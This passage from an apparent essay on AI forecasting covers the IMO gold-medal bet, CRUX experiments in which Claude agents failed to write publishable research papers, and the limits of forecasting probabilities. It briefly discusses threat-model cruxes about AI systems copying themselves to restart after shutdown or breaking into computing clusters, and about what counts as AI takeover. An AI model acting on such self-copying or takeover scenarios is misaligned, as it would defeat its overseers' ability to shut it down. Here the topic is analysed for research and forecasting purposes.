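Christiano also had to explain what "built" meant. The software had to be written, the computers had to exist, and someone had to have chosen which version to enter. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report only the best one. Traders on the market had argued about whether solving the 2024 problems with a new model would win the bet, until Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count.

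Even "gold medal" can mean different things depending on the test conditions. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold if they had several days for each problem, or if their team leader submitted only the best of six answers. Two people could therefore agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whether it had performed at gold-medal level. The wording didn't affect the result here, because the models had the same time limits as the students and the companies announced their scores within days.

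The bet's implications for takeoff are much less clear. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he had also said that it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. His theory of takeoff was mainly about fields where many companies compete.

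The scores are compatible with gradual progress. Google's system had earned 28 points the year before, though with more time and a more specialised method. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems were already performing at about the gold-medal level, because an earlier Google model had solved a fairly hard problem from the American olympiad. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how soon AI would win gold, but the main dispute was about how abruptly AI would become powerful. After the result, one commenter admitted to having lost track of which views had led to the bet.

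They might have learned more about the pace of AI from a question about mathematical research. When the models won gold, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought it obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the hypothesis, a result Bauschard lists among those from November 2026.

### Giving AI agents unpublished research questions

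Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to test their view with experiments. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a group whose 17 members have differing expectations about AI. The group gives long, messy real-world tasks to AI agents, which are systems that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a web browser. In the first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. It made two errors, and a person had to correct one of them.

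The next experiment bears more directly on the dispute with "AI 2027", which forecasts that AI will automate AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

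They rejected both agents' papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They spent less than half of their budgets for model use. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added qualifications to their papers.

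Before the experiment, eleven people recorded their forecasts. Nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents completed all the engineering without help. Seven expected the agents to manipulate or cherry-pick their results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of that kind. The sceptical forecasts were therefore wrong about engineering and honesty, even though the papers were poor.

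Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. They published the reviews and let other experts judge the evidence, which helps guard against bias. A second run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. But companies have released stronger models since July, so the result may already be out of date.

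The team also disagreed about how to describe the failure. The paper says that the agents lacked "creative problem solving", but some of its co-authors blame poor reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents could not abandon their first approach. The method of elimination suggests a test, which the team has not proposed. A new agent would receive the same question and the reviewers' criticisms, but no record of the failed approach. If it finds a much better approach, lock-in was probably the main problem. If it does no better, the agents probably lacked good ideas or the judgement to recognise them. A dispute between co-authors is substantive if they expect different results from this test, but may be only about what to call the failure if they expect the same result.

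"Open-ended" can also mean different things. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success on "open-ended" programming sessions as evidence of self-improvement. A language model judged whether Claude succeeded in those sessions. In the CRUX experiment, people who had worked on the question for months judged whether an agent had made an original contribution. AI could be getting better at open-ended work in Anthropic's sense while still failing at it in the CRUX sense.

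Those who expect faster progress can point to different tests, in which agents try to improve a score on a fixed metric. In one, agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, also on well-specified tasks. None of this contradicts the CRUX result, so both sides can accept all the evidence. They disagree about how much AI progress depends on research that nobody can score automatically.

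In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to argue that how much AI speeds up AI research depends heavily on open-ended research. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. With s = 100 and f = 0.5, research goes only about twice as fast, but with f = 0.99, it goes about 50 times as fast. The law therefore supports their conclusion only if a substantial share of the work is work that AI can't speed up, and "AI 2027" could accept the formula but dispute the size of that share.

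Narayanan and Kapoor say they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team of future evaluations. This would be an improvement, because someone who expects rapid self-improvement could help choose the research questions and say in advance which result would count against that view. At present, such a person can accept that the agents wrote two bad papers and reply that AI companies don't need papers of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say it remains to be seen whether recursive self-improvement requires this sort of research.

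### What probabilities leave out

Even careful resolution criteria can mean different things to different readers. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's study was unsure what a crux about self-copying AI required. Copies of a system might only have to restart one another when somebody switches one off, or the system might have to break into secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder. One forecaster could give the first event 60% and another give the second 10% without disagreeing about AI. Forecasters can reduce the risk of such misunderstandings by writing down how they would resolve a few borderline cases before they compare numbers.

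A clear question can also leave out what people care about. The Institute admits that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Suppose AI systems run the economy and the government, and people could vote to replace them but never want to. Two forecasters might agree that this will happen and that the definition counts it as a takeover, but disagree about whether it would be wonderful or catastrophic.

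Some substantive disputes can't be restated as bets. Two phenomenal realists who disagree about whether an AI system has experiences could bet on what it will say about itself, or on what a panel of philosophers will conclude in 2040, but neither result would settle their disagreement.

Differences of value don't show up in probabilities either. Many sceptics in the Institute's study considered their own forecasts worryingly high, although the group's median was only 0.12%. Suppose two legislators accept that figure and assume the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, so the expected loss is 9.6 million lives. One thinks no company may impose such a risk on everyone, while the other thinks the medicines AI could help discover are worth it. They might give identical answers to every forecasting question, including how many lives those medicines would save. But even without words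 like "safe" and "acceptable", they can still state their disagreement, which is about whether a company ought to need people's consent before risking their lives.
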